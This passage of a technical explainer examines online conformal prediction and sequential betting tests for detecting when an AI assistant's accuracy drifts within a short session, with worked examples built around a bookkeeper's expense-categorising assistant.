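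Their experiments used far more data than a session provides. In one, they predicted the volatility of stock prices and averaged coverage over 500 trading days at a time. Coverage strayed far from 90% on four of 12 stocks with a fixed level, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept it within the range expected if misses were independent. In the other experiment, they predicted vote counts in about 3,000 US counties, in the order in which time zones report, and averaged coverage over 300 counties at a time. These averaging windows are as long as seven to 12 of the bookkeeper's sessions.

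In the stock data, coverage also depended heavily on the choice of score. It stayed steady when Gibbs and Candès divided each prediction error by the volatility the model predicted, but swung much more widely when they used the raw error, which grows whenever the market becomes turbulent. For the bookkeeper, the equivalent of the better score is a stated confidence that falls on foreign receipts, which leaves the threshold update little to correct.

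### Full sets, empty sets and regret

A procedure can meet the long-run target without using any information about the expenses. If it offers every account on 36 turns and no account on the other four, its coverage is exactly 90%. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives such an alternation as an example of a trivial solution. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) discusses a related criticism by Bastani and colleagues, that the adaptive update may reach its coverage merely by reacting to past mistakes. Sets that are too small would then offset sets that are too large, and the level would rarely be right.

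The update can fall into this pattern without any change to the algorithm. If the assistant gives the right account almost no probability for a long stretch, every finite threshold excludes it. At γ = 0.05 the level then settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine full sets. Coverage is exactly 90%, but no set is a useful shortlist. The bound from the proof gets smaller as γ grows, so choosing γ to minimise it produces large swings in the level. At γ = 1 the bound is below 0.05 over 40 turns, but one miss lowers the level by 0.9 and usually makes the next several sets full.

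One reply is to measure regret as well as coverage. Regret is a procedure's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. With a 10% target, the pinball loss is 0.9 times the gap between the threshold and the right answer's score when the threshold is below that score, and 0.1 times the gap when it is above. If the right answer scores 0.80, a threshold of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.09 and a threshold of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.01.

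Bhatnagar and colleagues show that the adaptive update, when applied directly to the threshold, is gradient descent on this loss. With a suitable step size, its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of turns, while the trivial procedure's regret grows in proportion to the number of turns. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed threshold is 0.9, with an average loss of 0.045 per turn. The trivial procedure, which alternates between full and empty sets, has an average loss of 0.09. Over many thousands of turns, this difference adds up to enough for a regret bound to exclude the trivial procedure, but over 40 turns it adds up to only 1.8, and whether the bound excludes the procedure depends on the bound's constants.

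Another reply is to report local coverage, the share of turns within a moving window where the set contains the correct answer. High local coverage rules out long stretches of failure, but not the trivial solution. A method that returns an empty set every tenth turn and the set of all possible answers on the other nine has 90% coverage in every ten-turn window. Set size is a more direct check for this. The equivalent check for an escalation signal is the share of correct outputs it sends to a person.

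The most demanding approach is to measure the loss from the resulting decisions, as Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) do in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*. In each round, their method compares several candidate sets and selects the one whose recommended action has the lowest estimated loss. An offset shared by all the candidates rises after a miss and falls after a hit, which keeps the long-run miss rate on target. The coverage guarantee is therefore essentially the one that Gibbs and Candès proved.

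The method was tested on four decision problems, which involved flagging consumer complaints for review, electricity prices, air quality and river floods. On all four, the average loss was lower than with prediction sets from adaptive conformal inference or its 2023 successor. Procedures with nearly the same coverage guarantee can thus differ in how well they support a decision, so an operator has to compare them on the losses that result.

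### Combining step sizes

Gibbs and Candès (2023) remove the need to choose the step size γ. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs eight copies of the update side by side, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. After each turn, the method reduces the relative weight of copies with high pinball loss and redistributes a small share of the total weight evenly so that no copy drops out. It then uses the weighted average of the eight levels.

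DtACI gives recent losses more weight than old ones, which helps it adapt after an abrupt change. In one simulation with three equal phases, the data shifted by small amounts in the first phase, large amounts in the second and small amounts again in the third. An earlier method that gives all past losses similar importance was slow to increase its step size in the second phase and never reduced it in the third. DtACI increased its step size in the second phase and reduced it in the third. It did slightly worse than the earlier method on stable data because it never stops adjusting.

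The theory bounds DtACI's average loss over any interval of a length chosen in advance. Under further assumptions on the scores, this also bounds local coverage. However, DtACI lacks the exact long-run guarantee. With constant tuning parameters, its average miss rate can settle slightly away from the target, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples. They also found no sign that coverage came from alternating errors.

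The experiments used parameters tuned for intervals of 500 steps, and with those settings the weights hardly change within a session. After the drop at turn 21 in the running example, a copy that moves immediately to the right level of 0.033 saves about 0.007 of pinball loss per turn compared with a copy that stays at 0.10, so after 20 turns it has only 1.4 times the other's weight. If the weights start equal, DtACI therefore behaves for most of a session like an average over eight fixed step sizes. Tuning for intervals of 20 turns would raise the ratio to 4.6, but the weights would then also respond more to chance.

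### Starting afresh at every turn

All eight copies in DtACI retain the effects of earlier turns. SAOCP, the strongly adaptive method of Bhatnagar and colleagues, instead starts a new copy at every turn and gives it a limited lifetime. The lifetime is a constant, usually eight, times the largest power of two that divides the turn number. A copy that starts at turn 21 runs for eight turns, one that starts at turn 22 runs for 16, and one that starts at turn 24 runs for 64. Shortly after the drop, several copies have therefore been updated only on turns from the second half. A betting scheme shifts weight to the copies that do better than the combined threshold.

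The aim is low regret over every interval, which is stricter than low regret over the whole session because the best single threshold for 40 turns may suit neither half. In forecasting tasks and in image classification under distribution shift, Bhatnagar and colleagues obtained better local coverage and smaller prediction sets than with earlier methods.

The guarantee itself has large constants. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which documents an R package for these methods, gives the bound on regret over any interval of m turns out of T as

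15D√(m(log T + 1)),

where D is the largest possible score. For a score between 0 and 1 and an interval that spans all 40 turns, this is about 205. The largest loss that any procedure with thresholds between 0 and 1 could incur in 40 turns is 36. The bound only falls below the largest possible loss at about 2,450 turns, so within one session it excludes nothing, including the alternation between full and empty sets.

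### Steps that shrink

Each copy in SAOCP uses a step size that shrinks over time. The step size is a constant divided by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, where the gradient is 0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss. As a result, the threshold settles on stable data. Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested this rule on its own, under the name SF-OGD.

The first steps are very large when a session starts with no past gradients. With the recommended constant of 0.58 for scores between 0 and 1, the first update is always 0.58, since the sum contains only one gradient. If the bookkeeper's session starts at a threshold of 0.70 and the first set is a hit, the threshold falls to 0.12, and only an account with a probability of at least 0.88 can enter the next set. If one turn in ten has been a miss, then by turn 40 a miss moves the threshold by about 0.27 and a hit by 0.03.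 By turn 1,000, a miss moves it by 0.055 and a hit by 0.006. An operator could avoid the large early steps by starting each session with a sum from past sessions, but the rule would then react less to a drop in reliability at turn 21.

### Predicting the next score

The methods described so far respond only after misses have happened. According to Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, conformal PID control also forecasts future scores, and it links the adaptive update to proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. PID controllers hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value by responding to the current error, the accumulated error and the trend.

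If the assistant's reliability declines gradually, a good forecast can raise the threshold before the misses accumulate. A sudden drop can't be forecast, because nothing signals it beforehand. The trend would also have to be similar across sessions, because 40 turns are too few to learn it from scratch.

### Recomputing old scores

The calibration set also causes delay, because after a shift it still contains scores from before the shift, and the usual methods leave those scores unchanged. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all of them at every step. When a new data point arrives, their method refits the prediction model and computes how far off the new model would have been on each earlier point if that point had been left out of the training data. The level still follows one of the adaptive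 updates described above, and with the original update the long-run guarantee still holds.

Refitting the model once for every earlier point would be slow, but some regression models have a shortcut. In these models, the prediction at a training point is a weighted sum of all observed outcomes, with weights that don't depend on the outcomes. The error at point i when the model is fitted without it is the ordinary error divided by 1 − S_ii, where S_ii is the weight of point i's outcome in its own prediction. If the ordinary error is 0.4 and S_ii is 0.2, the error without the point is 0.5. On electricity price data with a window of 250 points, an update took 1.4 milliseconds with the shortcuts and 2.9 seconds without them.

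In one simulation, Jun and Ohn generated 1,000 data points from a linear model with ten inputs and changed the coefficients at step 251. They repeated this 50 times with a 90% coverage target. With retrospective adjustment, local coverage stayed close to 90% after the shift, and the intervals quickly narrowed again. Three methods that left old scores unchanged had trouble adapting. Their calibration sets mixed errors from before and after the shift, so over the whole run their intervals were too wide and covered more than 90% of cases.

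The adjustment worked with all five update rules they tried. Even with a single, badly chosen step size γ, it did better than DtACI without the adjustment, so in this setting fresh scores mattered more than choosing γ well.

Jun and Ohn averaged local coverage over 250 steps, so their results do not show how many steps recovery took or whether it would fit into the last 20 turns of a session. The method also needs a prediction model that can learn from each new label, so it cannot be applied directly to a language model, whose weights are fixed during use. An operator could apply the method to a small regression model that predicts a numerical quality score from the language model's outputs, but the results so far cover only ordinary regression tasks, such as predicting crime rates and electricity prices.

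### Calibrated on short conversations, used on long ones

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) ran the adaptive update on 42,028 replies from 11,885 public conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. It predicted the number of tokens in the next reply, which determines the reply's cost, and did not assess whether the reply was correct. A linear regression predicted the number from the length of the preceding conversation, and a conformal margin added to the prediction was meant to cover the actual number in 90% of cases.

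Besanson sorted the conversations by length, calibrated the margin on the short ones (12,714 replies), and applied it to the long ones (29,314 replies). The fixed margin covered 98.8% of replies in the long conversations, so it was far too cautious and would have blocked replies that the budget allowed. The adaptive update with γ = 0.02 brought coverage down to 90.0%.

The shift in this test happened between conversations. Every reply in a long conversation, including the first, belonged to the second group, so the result does not show how the update reacts when one conversation changes partway through. Labels were also easy to get, since anyone can count the tokens as soon as a reply ends. Finally, the fixed margin failed by covering too much, whereas the bookkeeper's threshold covers too little.

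The 90.0% is also close to what the proof requires. If the update runs through all 29,314 replies in one sequence, the bound at γ = 0.02 keeps the average within 0.16 percentage points of the target for any data. If the update restarts with each conversation, the bound would exceed 1 even after 40 turns.

The bookkeeper could get the same long-run precision by carrying the level over from one session to the next. At γ = 0.05, the bound over 250 sessions of 40 turns is 0.19 percentage points. But the average then pools good and bad sessions, so good sessions allow more misses in later ones. Suppose a series of easy sessions has raised the level to 0.30. If the assistant then fails from the first turn of the next session, seven sets in a row can miss before the first full set, compared with three from a level of 0.10. Over the whole session, up to ten sets can miss instead of six.

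## Coverage guarantees that assume limited drift

The adaptive update bounds the average miss rate over many turns, whatever the data. A guarantee for a single turn, such as turn 30, requires assuming that the turn resembles those used to set its threshold. If the scores have drifted by no more than a known amount, the loss of coverage at that turn also has a known limit.

### Weighted scores and total variation

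The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the running example, the right account scores above 0.70 on 10% of early turns and 30% of late ones, so the distance between the early and late score distributions is at least 0.20.

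*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to bound the coverage of weighted split conformal prediction.

1. Before seeing any scores, fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each past turn, usually smaller for older turns.
2. Divide each weight by one plus the sum of all weights. The share left over goes to an infinite score, which stands in for the unknown score of the new turn.
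3. Sort the past scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the score at which the total reaches 1 − α.

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. For any weights,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of past turn i. The distance dᵢ compares the whole sequence of scores with the same sequence after the new score and score i trade places. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the turns are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two scores, because a swap affects two positions.

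Suppose the bookkeeper gives equal weight to the last 20 turns, the turns are independent, and the score distribution moves by at most 0.01 per turn. The most recent score then comes from a distribution at most 0.01 away, and the oldest from one at most 0.20 away. Each has a share of 1/21, so the loss of coverage is at most

2 × (0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.20)/21 = 0.20.

A 90% target therefore guarantees only 70% coverage at this turn. Drift of 0.01 per turn is not extreme, because the error probability alone moves by about 0.008 per turn in the gradual decline described earlier, where it rises from 10% to 40% over 40 turns.

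The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller than the bound. At turn 21 of the running example, all 19 calibration scores come from before the drop. If early and late scores are exactly 0.20 apart, the bound allows a loss of 0.34, but coverage falls by only 0.20. Coverage can also rise when the data drift, and Barber and colleagues note that predicting which will happen requires further assumptions.

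### Recent data or enough data

With equal weights on the last k turns and drift of 0.01 per turn, the largest possible coverage loss is 0.01 × k. A shorter window reduces this loss but leaves fewer scores for setting the threshold. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted scores that a weighted set is equivalent to. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals k for k equal weights.

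The last column below gives the approximate standard deviation of coverage that results from having few scores, √(0.09/effective size), when nothing drifts.

| Weights on past turns | Effective sample size | Largest loss from drift | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 9, equal | 9 | 9 points | 10.0 points |
| Last 20, equal | 20 | 20 points | 6.7 points |
| All 39, falling 5% per turn of age | 30 | 26 points | 5.5 points |
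| All 39, equal | 39 | 39 points | 4.8 points |

With drift of 0.01 per turn, the shortest equally weighted window that gives a finite threshold at a 90% target is nine turns, and it guarantees 81% coverage. Changing the target doesn't help, because a higher target needs more turns, which adds more drift, and a lower target gives up coverage directly. At this drift rate, the bound can't guarantee much more than 81% for any choice of target and weights unless the set contains every account. A 90% guarantee requires a target of about 95%, a window of 18 turns and drift of at most 0.0026 per turn.

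Weights that fall too quickly are useless. If they fall by 10% for each turn of age, their sum stays below 9 however long the session lasts. The infinite score's share of the total weight then always stays above 10%, so every prediction set with a 90% coverage target contains every account.

Barber and colleagues used weights that fall by 1% per step, giving an effective sample size of up to 199. In a simulation of 2,000 data points with two abrupt changes, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of cases and the weighted version covered 88.4%, with intervals 14% wider. On 3,444 observations of electricity transfers in Australia, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. Over 39 turns, the same weights have an effective sample size of 38.5, so they hardly differ from equal weights.

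An operator might prefer to select the window using the data. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, compute a threshold from each possible window and check whether it gives the right miss rate on shorter, more recent windows. They count any discrepancy larger than chance would explain as drift, then pick the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and sampling error.

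The underlying bound applies to the coverage of the actual threshold, given the scores behind it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between this coverage and the target is at most

φ + 1.25 × √(2α(1 − α) log(2/δ)/B) + 4 log(2/δ)/B.

B is the number of scores in the window. The drift term φ is the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the current score distribution and any other in the window. This distance is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between two distributions' probabilities that a score falls below the threshold, so it never exceeds the total variation distance. At a 90% target with δ = 0.1, the two sampling terms add up to 0.45 for 40 scores, and reducing that sum to 0.05 takes about 740 scores.

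The allowance for chance is even larger when the method chooses the window, because it compares many windows. With one score per turn and the settings used in the theorem, the allowance exceeds any discrepancy possible in 40 turns. The estimated drift is then always zero, so the method uses the whole session regardless of the labels.

### Coverage gaps added up over the session

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, assess a method by its coverage at every turn. At each turn they take the probability that the set contains the right answer, given all the data so far, and measure its distance from the target. The training-conditional regret is the expected sum of these gaps:

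regret = Σₜ E|coverage at turn t given the past − (1 − α)|.

In this sum, unlike in a long-run average, too much coverage on one turn doesn't offset too little on another. The trivial procedure described earlier, which offers every account on 36 turns and none on four, meets the 90% target on average but has a regret of 36 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 7.2. In the running example, the fixed threshold of 0.70 has a regret of 4.0, because its coverage differs from the target by 0.20 on each of 20 late turns. Offering every account on all 40 turns also gives a regret of 4.0, because coverage of 100% is 0.1 above the target on each turn.

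Their algorithm, DriftOCP, keeps a threshold until the labels show that it no longer fits.

1. Divide time into rounds of at most 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on turns. Each round takes its threshold from the scores of the round before.
2. After every label, look back to each earlier turn of the current round. Count the hits since that turn, subtract the expected number, and divide by the square root of the number of turns.
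3. If the result is above a limit in either direction for any starting turn, declare drift and begin again with a round of three turns. The old threshold stays in use for those three turns.

Checking every starting turn matters because an early surplus of hits could otherwise cancel a later surplus of misses.

In a 40-turn session without an alarm, the rounds cover turns 1 to 3, 4 to 12 and 13 to 39, and another starts at turn 40. The drop at turn 21 falls inside a long round whose threshold is based on nine scores. The proof uses a limit of at least 28, and exceeding it would take nearly 1,000 misses in a row. Liang and colleagues used a limit of 4 in their experiments. Even if every set from turn 21 on missed, the statistic for those turns would reach only 3.9 by turn 39.

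An operator could choose a lower limit. In a stable session the statistic has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a limit of 1 is more than three standard deviations away. But after reliability drops, with a miss rate of 30% instead of 10%, the average statistic takes 25 turns to reach 1, and only 20 turns remain.

The experiments ran for 10,000 steps, with abrupt changes at steps 4,000 and 7,000. DriftOCP's regret was comparable to that of the adaptive update with the best step size for each setting. An operator would know that step size only afterwards.

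### The optimal rates over 40 turns

Up to logarithmic factors, DriftOCP's regret over T turns grows no faster than

- √((N + 1)T) if the score distribution changes abruptly N times, and
- √T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it drifts smoothly, where K is the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between successive turns.

Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve better rates in the worst case.

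The first rate comes from having to estimate the threshold again after each change. A threshold based on n scores typically has a coverage error proportional to 1/√n, and these errors add up to about √m over m turns. If N changes split the session into N + 1 equal parts, the total is proportional to √((N + 1)T). Under smooth drift, a longer window reduces the sampling error but includes more drift. The two effects balance at a window of about (T/K)^(2/3) turns, which gives the second rate. With T = 40 and K = 0.3, this window is 26 turns, more than half the session.

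Ignoring constants, the rates give a regret of 8.9 for one abrupt change in 40 turns and 14.2 for smooth drift with K = 0.3. Both are far above the regret of 4.0 from offering every account every time. The rates describe how regret grows, so they are informative only over long periods. For one change in 10,000 turns, for example, the first rate gives an average regret of 0.014 per turn.

We can calculate the regret for the second half of the running example directly, without the unknown constants. Suppose someone tells the bookkeeper exactly when reliability drops, and she starts a new calibration set at turn 21. Turns 21 to 29 have fewer than nine new scores, so their prediction sets contain every account and contribute 0.9 to the regret. The remaining 11 turns contribute about 0.7. The total is 1.6, compared with 4.0 for the old threshold and 2.0 for offering every account from turn 21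 on. By this measure, knowing exactly when reliability drops is only a little better than sending the rest of the session to a person, though it does produce 11 usable shortlists.

### When errors cause later errors

Both DriftOCP and Han and colleagues' window selection method assume that turns are independent. The distribution may change over time, but what happened at turn 20 must not affect turn 21. This assumption fails within a session if a model makes more mistakes when its context contains earlier ones, as in the experiments with altered histories.

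Suppose misses cluster like the errors in the software-engineering runs described earlier, with a long-run rate of 4.8%. A threshold with exactly this target rate would have no regret if turns were independent. But the probability of a miss is 3.0% after a hit and 40.4% after a miss, so the regret is about 1.4 over 40 turns even though nothing has drifted. Clustering also makes DriftOCP's statistic more variable, which would trigger more false alarms at a low limit.

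If the bookkeeper corrects an entry, the assistant sees a different history at the next turn, which may change its later errors. The sequence of distributions then also depends on which turns the method escalated, but the regret analysis treats the sequence as given.

The bound of Barber and colleagues doesn't require independence, but dependence increases the distances it subtracts from coverage. In a stable sequence, swapping the latest outcome with one from the middle of the session changes the joint distribution by about 0.05 with the software-engineering pattern and about 0.15 with the computer-use figures. The guarantee would therefore lose roughly 5 or 15 percentage points even without drift.

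Part of this loss comes from the method of proof. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) explains why ordinary split conformal prediction often works well on dependent data. Swapping two points breaks their links with their neighbours, which can change the joint distribution greatly. Barber and Pananjady instead swap whole stretches of the sequence and delete a few points where the stretches meet. The resulting distance, which they call the switch coefficient, is small if dependence fades within a few turns and the distribution stays stable.

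In their simulation, each error was a sum of t + 1 consecutive noise terms, and the loss of coverage was roughly proportional to t/n for n calibration points. This loss is negligible over thousands of observations, but in a 40-turn session, dependence that lasts five turns spans an eighth of the data. A session with drift also violates the stability condition, so this result cannot replace a limit on drift.

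### Similarity weights against a short window

Weights can also depend on what a turn is about. When foreign receipts appear, earlier foreign receipts may be more informative than recent domestic ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested this idea on streams of separate prompts. Their method gives more weight to past prompts with similar sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). If the current prompt is unlike past ones, it relies more on the most recent prompts. It also uses the adaptive update to adjust the level after each miss.

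The main comparison was between PromptShift-CRC and the adaptive update on a plain window as long as PromptShift-CRC's recent window. The tests used five simulated streams with abrupt changes, each run with 30 random seeds, and a target miss rate of 10%. Over the 150 steps after each change, PromptShift-CRC had a miss rate of 9.0% and the plain window 8.8%. Without the online update, PromptShift-CRC's miss rate was 21.4%. DtACI, which averages over several step sizes, had the lowest miss rate at 7.9%, partly because its overall coverage was slightly above the target.

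On real GPT-2 continuations scored for toxicity, PromptShift-CRC had a miss rate of 9.5% after a change, compared with 10.0% for the plain window and 9.3% for a longer plain window. Because a method can reduce misses by setting higher thresholds, Opoku and Banahene also compared methods at equal average thresholds. The miss rate of PromptShift-CRC then differed from that of plain windows by at most 0.55 percentage points on average in every setting, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

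Topic similarity was a weak guide to risk. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the median risk score ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across four broad categories, but the 90th percentile, which determines the threshold, ranged only from 0.955 to 0.980. In the toxicity data, the 90th percentile varied more, from 0.004 to 0.583, but the similarity weights were almost equal, with an effective sample size of 727 out of 768. Sharper weighting reduced the effective sample size to 67 without a consistent gain.

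PromptShift-CRC spares the operator from choosing a window. The best plain window was the shortest one on the simulated streams and the longest on the toxicity data, and PromptShift-CRC always beat the worst choice. However, these windows are much longer than a session. The recent window for MMLU held 128 prompts, more than three of the bookkeeper's sessions. The language models were also small.

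Opoku and Banahene also tested whether the distance between the current prompt and the weighted past could predict misses. It barely beat chance on MMLU and did worse than chance on the toxicity data. One version of their coverage bound includes this distance, but multiplies it by an unknown constant that links changes in prompts to changes in risk.

### Why the session cannot supply the drift limit

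The calculations above assumed 0.01 per turn. To check that figure, the bookkeeper would have to compare score distributions at different turns, but each turn provides only one score. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), which studies weights that depend on the data, states that the total variation terms cannot be computed from a single stream. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) notes that the coverage loss cannot be calculated before acting, because the outcome is still unknown. Unlabelled data could help estimate this loss only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same in a specified way. A decline in the assistant's accuracy on the same kind of expense would violate such an assumption.

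Comparing miss rates between the two halves of a session is an imprecise way to detect drift. If the miss probability starts at 10% and rises by 0.01 per turn, the expected miss rates are 19.5% in the first half and 39.5% in the second. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 14 points, so chance could easily hide it. At 0.0026 per turn, the fastest drift that allows a 90% guarantee, the expected difference is 5 points with a standard error of 11. A session could therefore drift several times faster than the guarantee permits without the labels showing it.

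Even perfect knowledge of past drift would not let us conclude anything certain about the next turn. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proves a result of this kind for methods that calibrate on other units observed at the same time. For the bookkeeper, these could be other sessions in progress. The paper constructs two situations in which everything observed before the outcome has the same distribution, even if every past outcome is known. In one, the target matches the other units exactly and the paper's method never misses, while in the other, the mismatch is as large as possible and the method misses half the time. No amount of data can distinguish the two situations without an assumption that links the target to the other units.

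Barber and colleagues suggest that rough knowledge, such as knowing that drift is gradual, is often enough to choose sensible weights. Stating an error guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the drift, because the guaranteed coverage depends on it. Past sessions can show how much scores usually drift by turn 30, but an average over sessions does not limit how far they can drift in the current one.

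## Testing whether stated confidence still matches accuracy

A session has too few labels to measure how fast reliability drifts, but it may have enough to show that the model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The gambler in the first section bet against a fixed error rate of 10%. If the model states a confidence at every turn, the gambler can bet against that number instead, and the false alarm guarantee then holds no matter how fast reliability drifts.

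### A bet against the stated confidence

Let p_t be the confidence that the model states at turn t, and let Y_t be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated, in the sequential sense, if at every turn

P(Y_t = 1 | everything known before the label) = p_t.

This is stricter than requiring a calibration error of zero. Suppose an assistant always states 90% confidence and is right on 90% of entries overall, but on only 60% of the entries that follow a mistake. Its calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident on entries that follow a mistake.

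At each turn, the gambler chooses a number λ_t before seeing the label and then multiplies their wealth by

1 + λ_t(Y_t − p_t).

The wealth can't become negative if λ_t lies between −1/(1 − p_t) and 1/p_t. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) notes that essentially every valid bet on a single yes-or-no outcome has this form.

The proof of validity takes two lines:

1. λ_t and p_t are fixed before the label arrives, so for a calibrated model the expected factor is 1 + λ_t(p_t − p_t) = 1.
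2. The expected wealth therefore stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Operators mostly worry about overconfidence, which the gambler can test for by using only values of λ_t at or below zero. Wrong answers then raise the wealth and right answers lower it. When the accuracy is at least p_t, the expected factor is at most 1, so the 5% limit also holds for models whose accuracy is higher than their stated confidence.

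If the bookkeeper's assistant states 90% confidence on every entry, betting against its stated confidence is the same as the earlier bet against a fixed error rate of 10%. The two bets differ if the assistant states 60% on foreign receipts and is right on 60% of them. The bet against stated confidence then stays fair, while the bet against the fixed rate would typically raise an alarm after about ten such receipts.

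### How fast the evidence grows

With a stated confidence of 90%, λ can be as low as −10. At that limit, a wrong answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 10 and a right answer reduces it to zero. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, this bet maximizes expected wealth, but the first right answer ruins the gambler.

Wealth after many turns is a product, so its typical size depends on the average logarithm of the factors. If the true accuracy is π, the λ that maximises this average is (π − p)/(p(1 − p)). A right answer then multiplies the wealth by π/p and a wrong one by (1 − π)/(1 − p). The average logarithm, or growth rate, is

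g = π log(π/p) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − p)),

and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly log(20)/g turns. The table applies this to an assistant that always states 90%. Its last column gives the probability of an alarm within 20 turns if turns are independent.

| True accuracy | Best λ | Factor after a right / wrong answer | Growth rate g | Turns to reach 20 | Alarm within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
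| 50% | −4.4 | 0.56 / 5 | 0.511 | 6 | 97% |
| 60% | −3.3 | 0.67 / 4 | 0.311 | 10 | 87% |
| 70% | −2.2 | 0.78 / 3 | 0.154 | 20 | 62% |
| 80% | −1.1 | 0.89 / 2 | 0.044 | 67 | 10% |

For small gaps, the growth rate is roughly the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, divided by 2p(1 − p). A gap half as large therefore takes three to four times as long to detect. A test can catch a collapse in accuracy within a 40-turn session, but it will usually miss a decline of 10 percentage points.

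Detection time also depends on the stated confidence. A 20-point drop in accuracy takes about 6 turns to detect if the model states 99% confidence, 20 turns if it states 90% and 34 turns if it states 70%. Errors should be very rare at 99% confidence, so each one is strong evidence that accuracy has dropped. Reducing the false alarm level from 5% to 1% makes every detection time about 50% longer.

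### Unknown size and onset

These times assume that the gambler knows the new accuracy and starts betting when it takes effect. A gambler who prepares for an accuracy of 50% when the true figure is 80% typically loses about 14% of their wealth per turn, even though the assistant is overconfident. Preparing for 80% when the true figure is 50% delays detection from about 6 turns to about 10, so betting too little is the safer mistake when the new accuracy is uncertain.

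The gambler can also divide the initial unit between several bet sizes. With equal stakes on accuracies of 50%, 70% and 80%, the bet that matches the actual accuracy starts with a third of a unit, so it has to grow 60-fold instead of 20-fold. Detection then takes up to about 8, 27 and 92 turns, respectively. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) averages over five bet sizes in a related test, which decides whether to adopt a correction to a language model's confidence scores. In 47,400 replayed splits of the data, the test adopted a correction that reduced the error on held-out data 42.95% of the time, compared with 15.09% for a rule based on confidence bounds.

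Detection is harder when the onset is unknown. Spreading the stake equally over 40 possible starting turns gave an alarm at turn 35 of the running example, but this method requires knowing the maximum length of the session in advance.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which monitors a model's calibration indefinitely. It gives a bet starting at turn τ 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the stake, and these shares add up to 1 over all starting turns. A bet starting at turn 21 gets 1/462 of the stake, so on its own it would have to grow 9,240-fold to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. If the bookkeeper's gambler uses these shares and the errors occur as before, the total wealth doesn't reach 20 until turn 40, the last turn of the session.

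PITMonitor also has to learn what a change looks like. It divides its data into 100 bins, and its wealth barely moves during roughly the first 100 observations. In a simulation with an abrupt change after 2,500 stable predictions, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in the other 96.2%, after an average of 77 predictions. ADWIN, an older detector whose guarantee does not cover a whole stream, took 27 predictions and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Both delays are short in a stream of thousands of predictions, but both are longer than the 20 turns left in the bookkeeper's session.

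### Weather and inflation forecasts

Sequential calibration tests of this kind come from forecasting. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) developed them for forecasts that give a probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. For each forecast, the tests use the probability it gave to values at or below the one that occurred. This number is called the probability integral transform (PIT), and if the forecasts are calibrated, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

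The gambler fits a flexible curve to the past PIT values and bets that the next one will follow it, so the bet adapts to the kind of miscalibration seen so far. If the forecasts have mostly been too low, past PIT values cluster near 1, and the gambler's wealth grows when the next value is also near 1. To keep the fit stable, the gambler doesn't bet on the first ten observations, which would be a quarter of a 40-turn session.

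In simulations with 360 observations, Arnold and colleagues compared this method with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test run once on all the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting forecasts that were too high or too low, while the sequential test was better at detecting forecasts with the wrong spread. The two had similar power overall, but only because the sequential test could stop and reject as soon as the wealth reached 20. Using only the final wealth led to fewer rejections, because the wealth sometimes reached 20 and then fell back below it.

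They also tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations, with more than 1,800 days of data per station. They used the first year only to estimate the curve. On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than forecast, but the wealth grew mainly in the first half of each year. The forecasters had fitted separate models for April to September and October to March, which didn't match this pattern. Tracking the wealth over time therefore also showed when the model was wrong.

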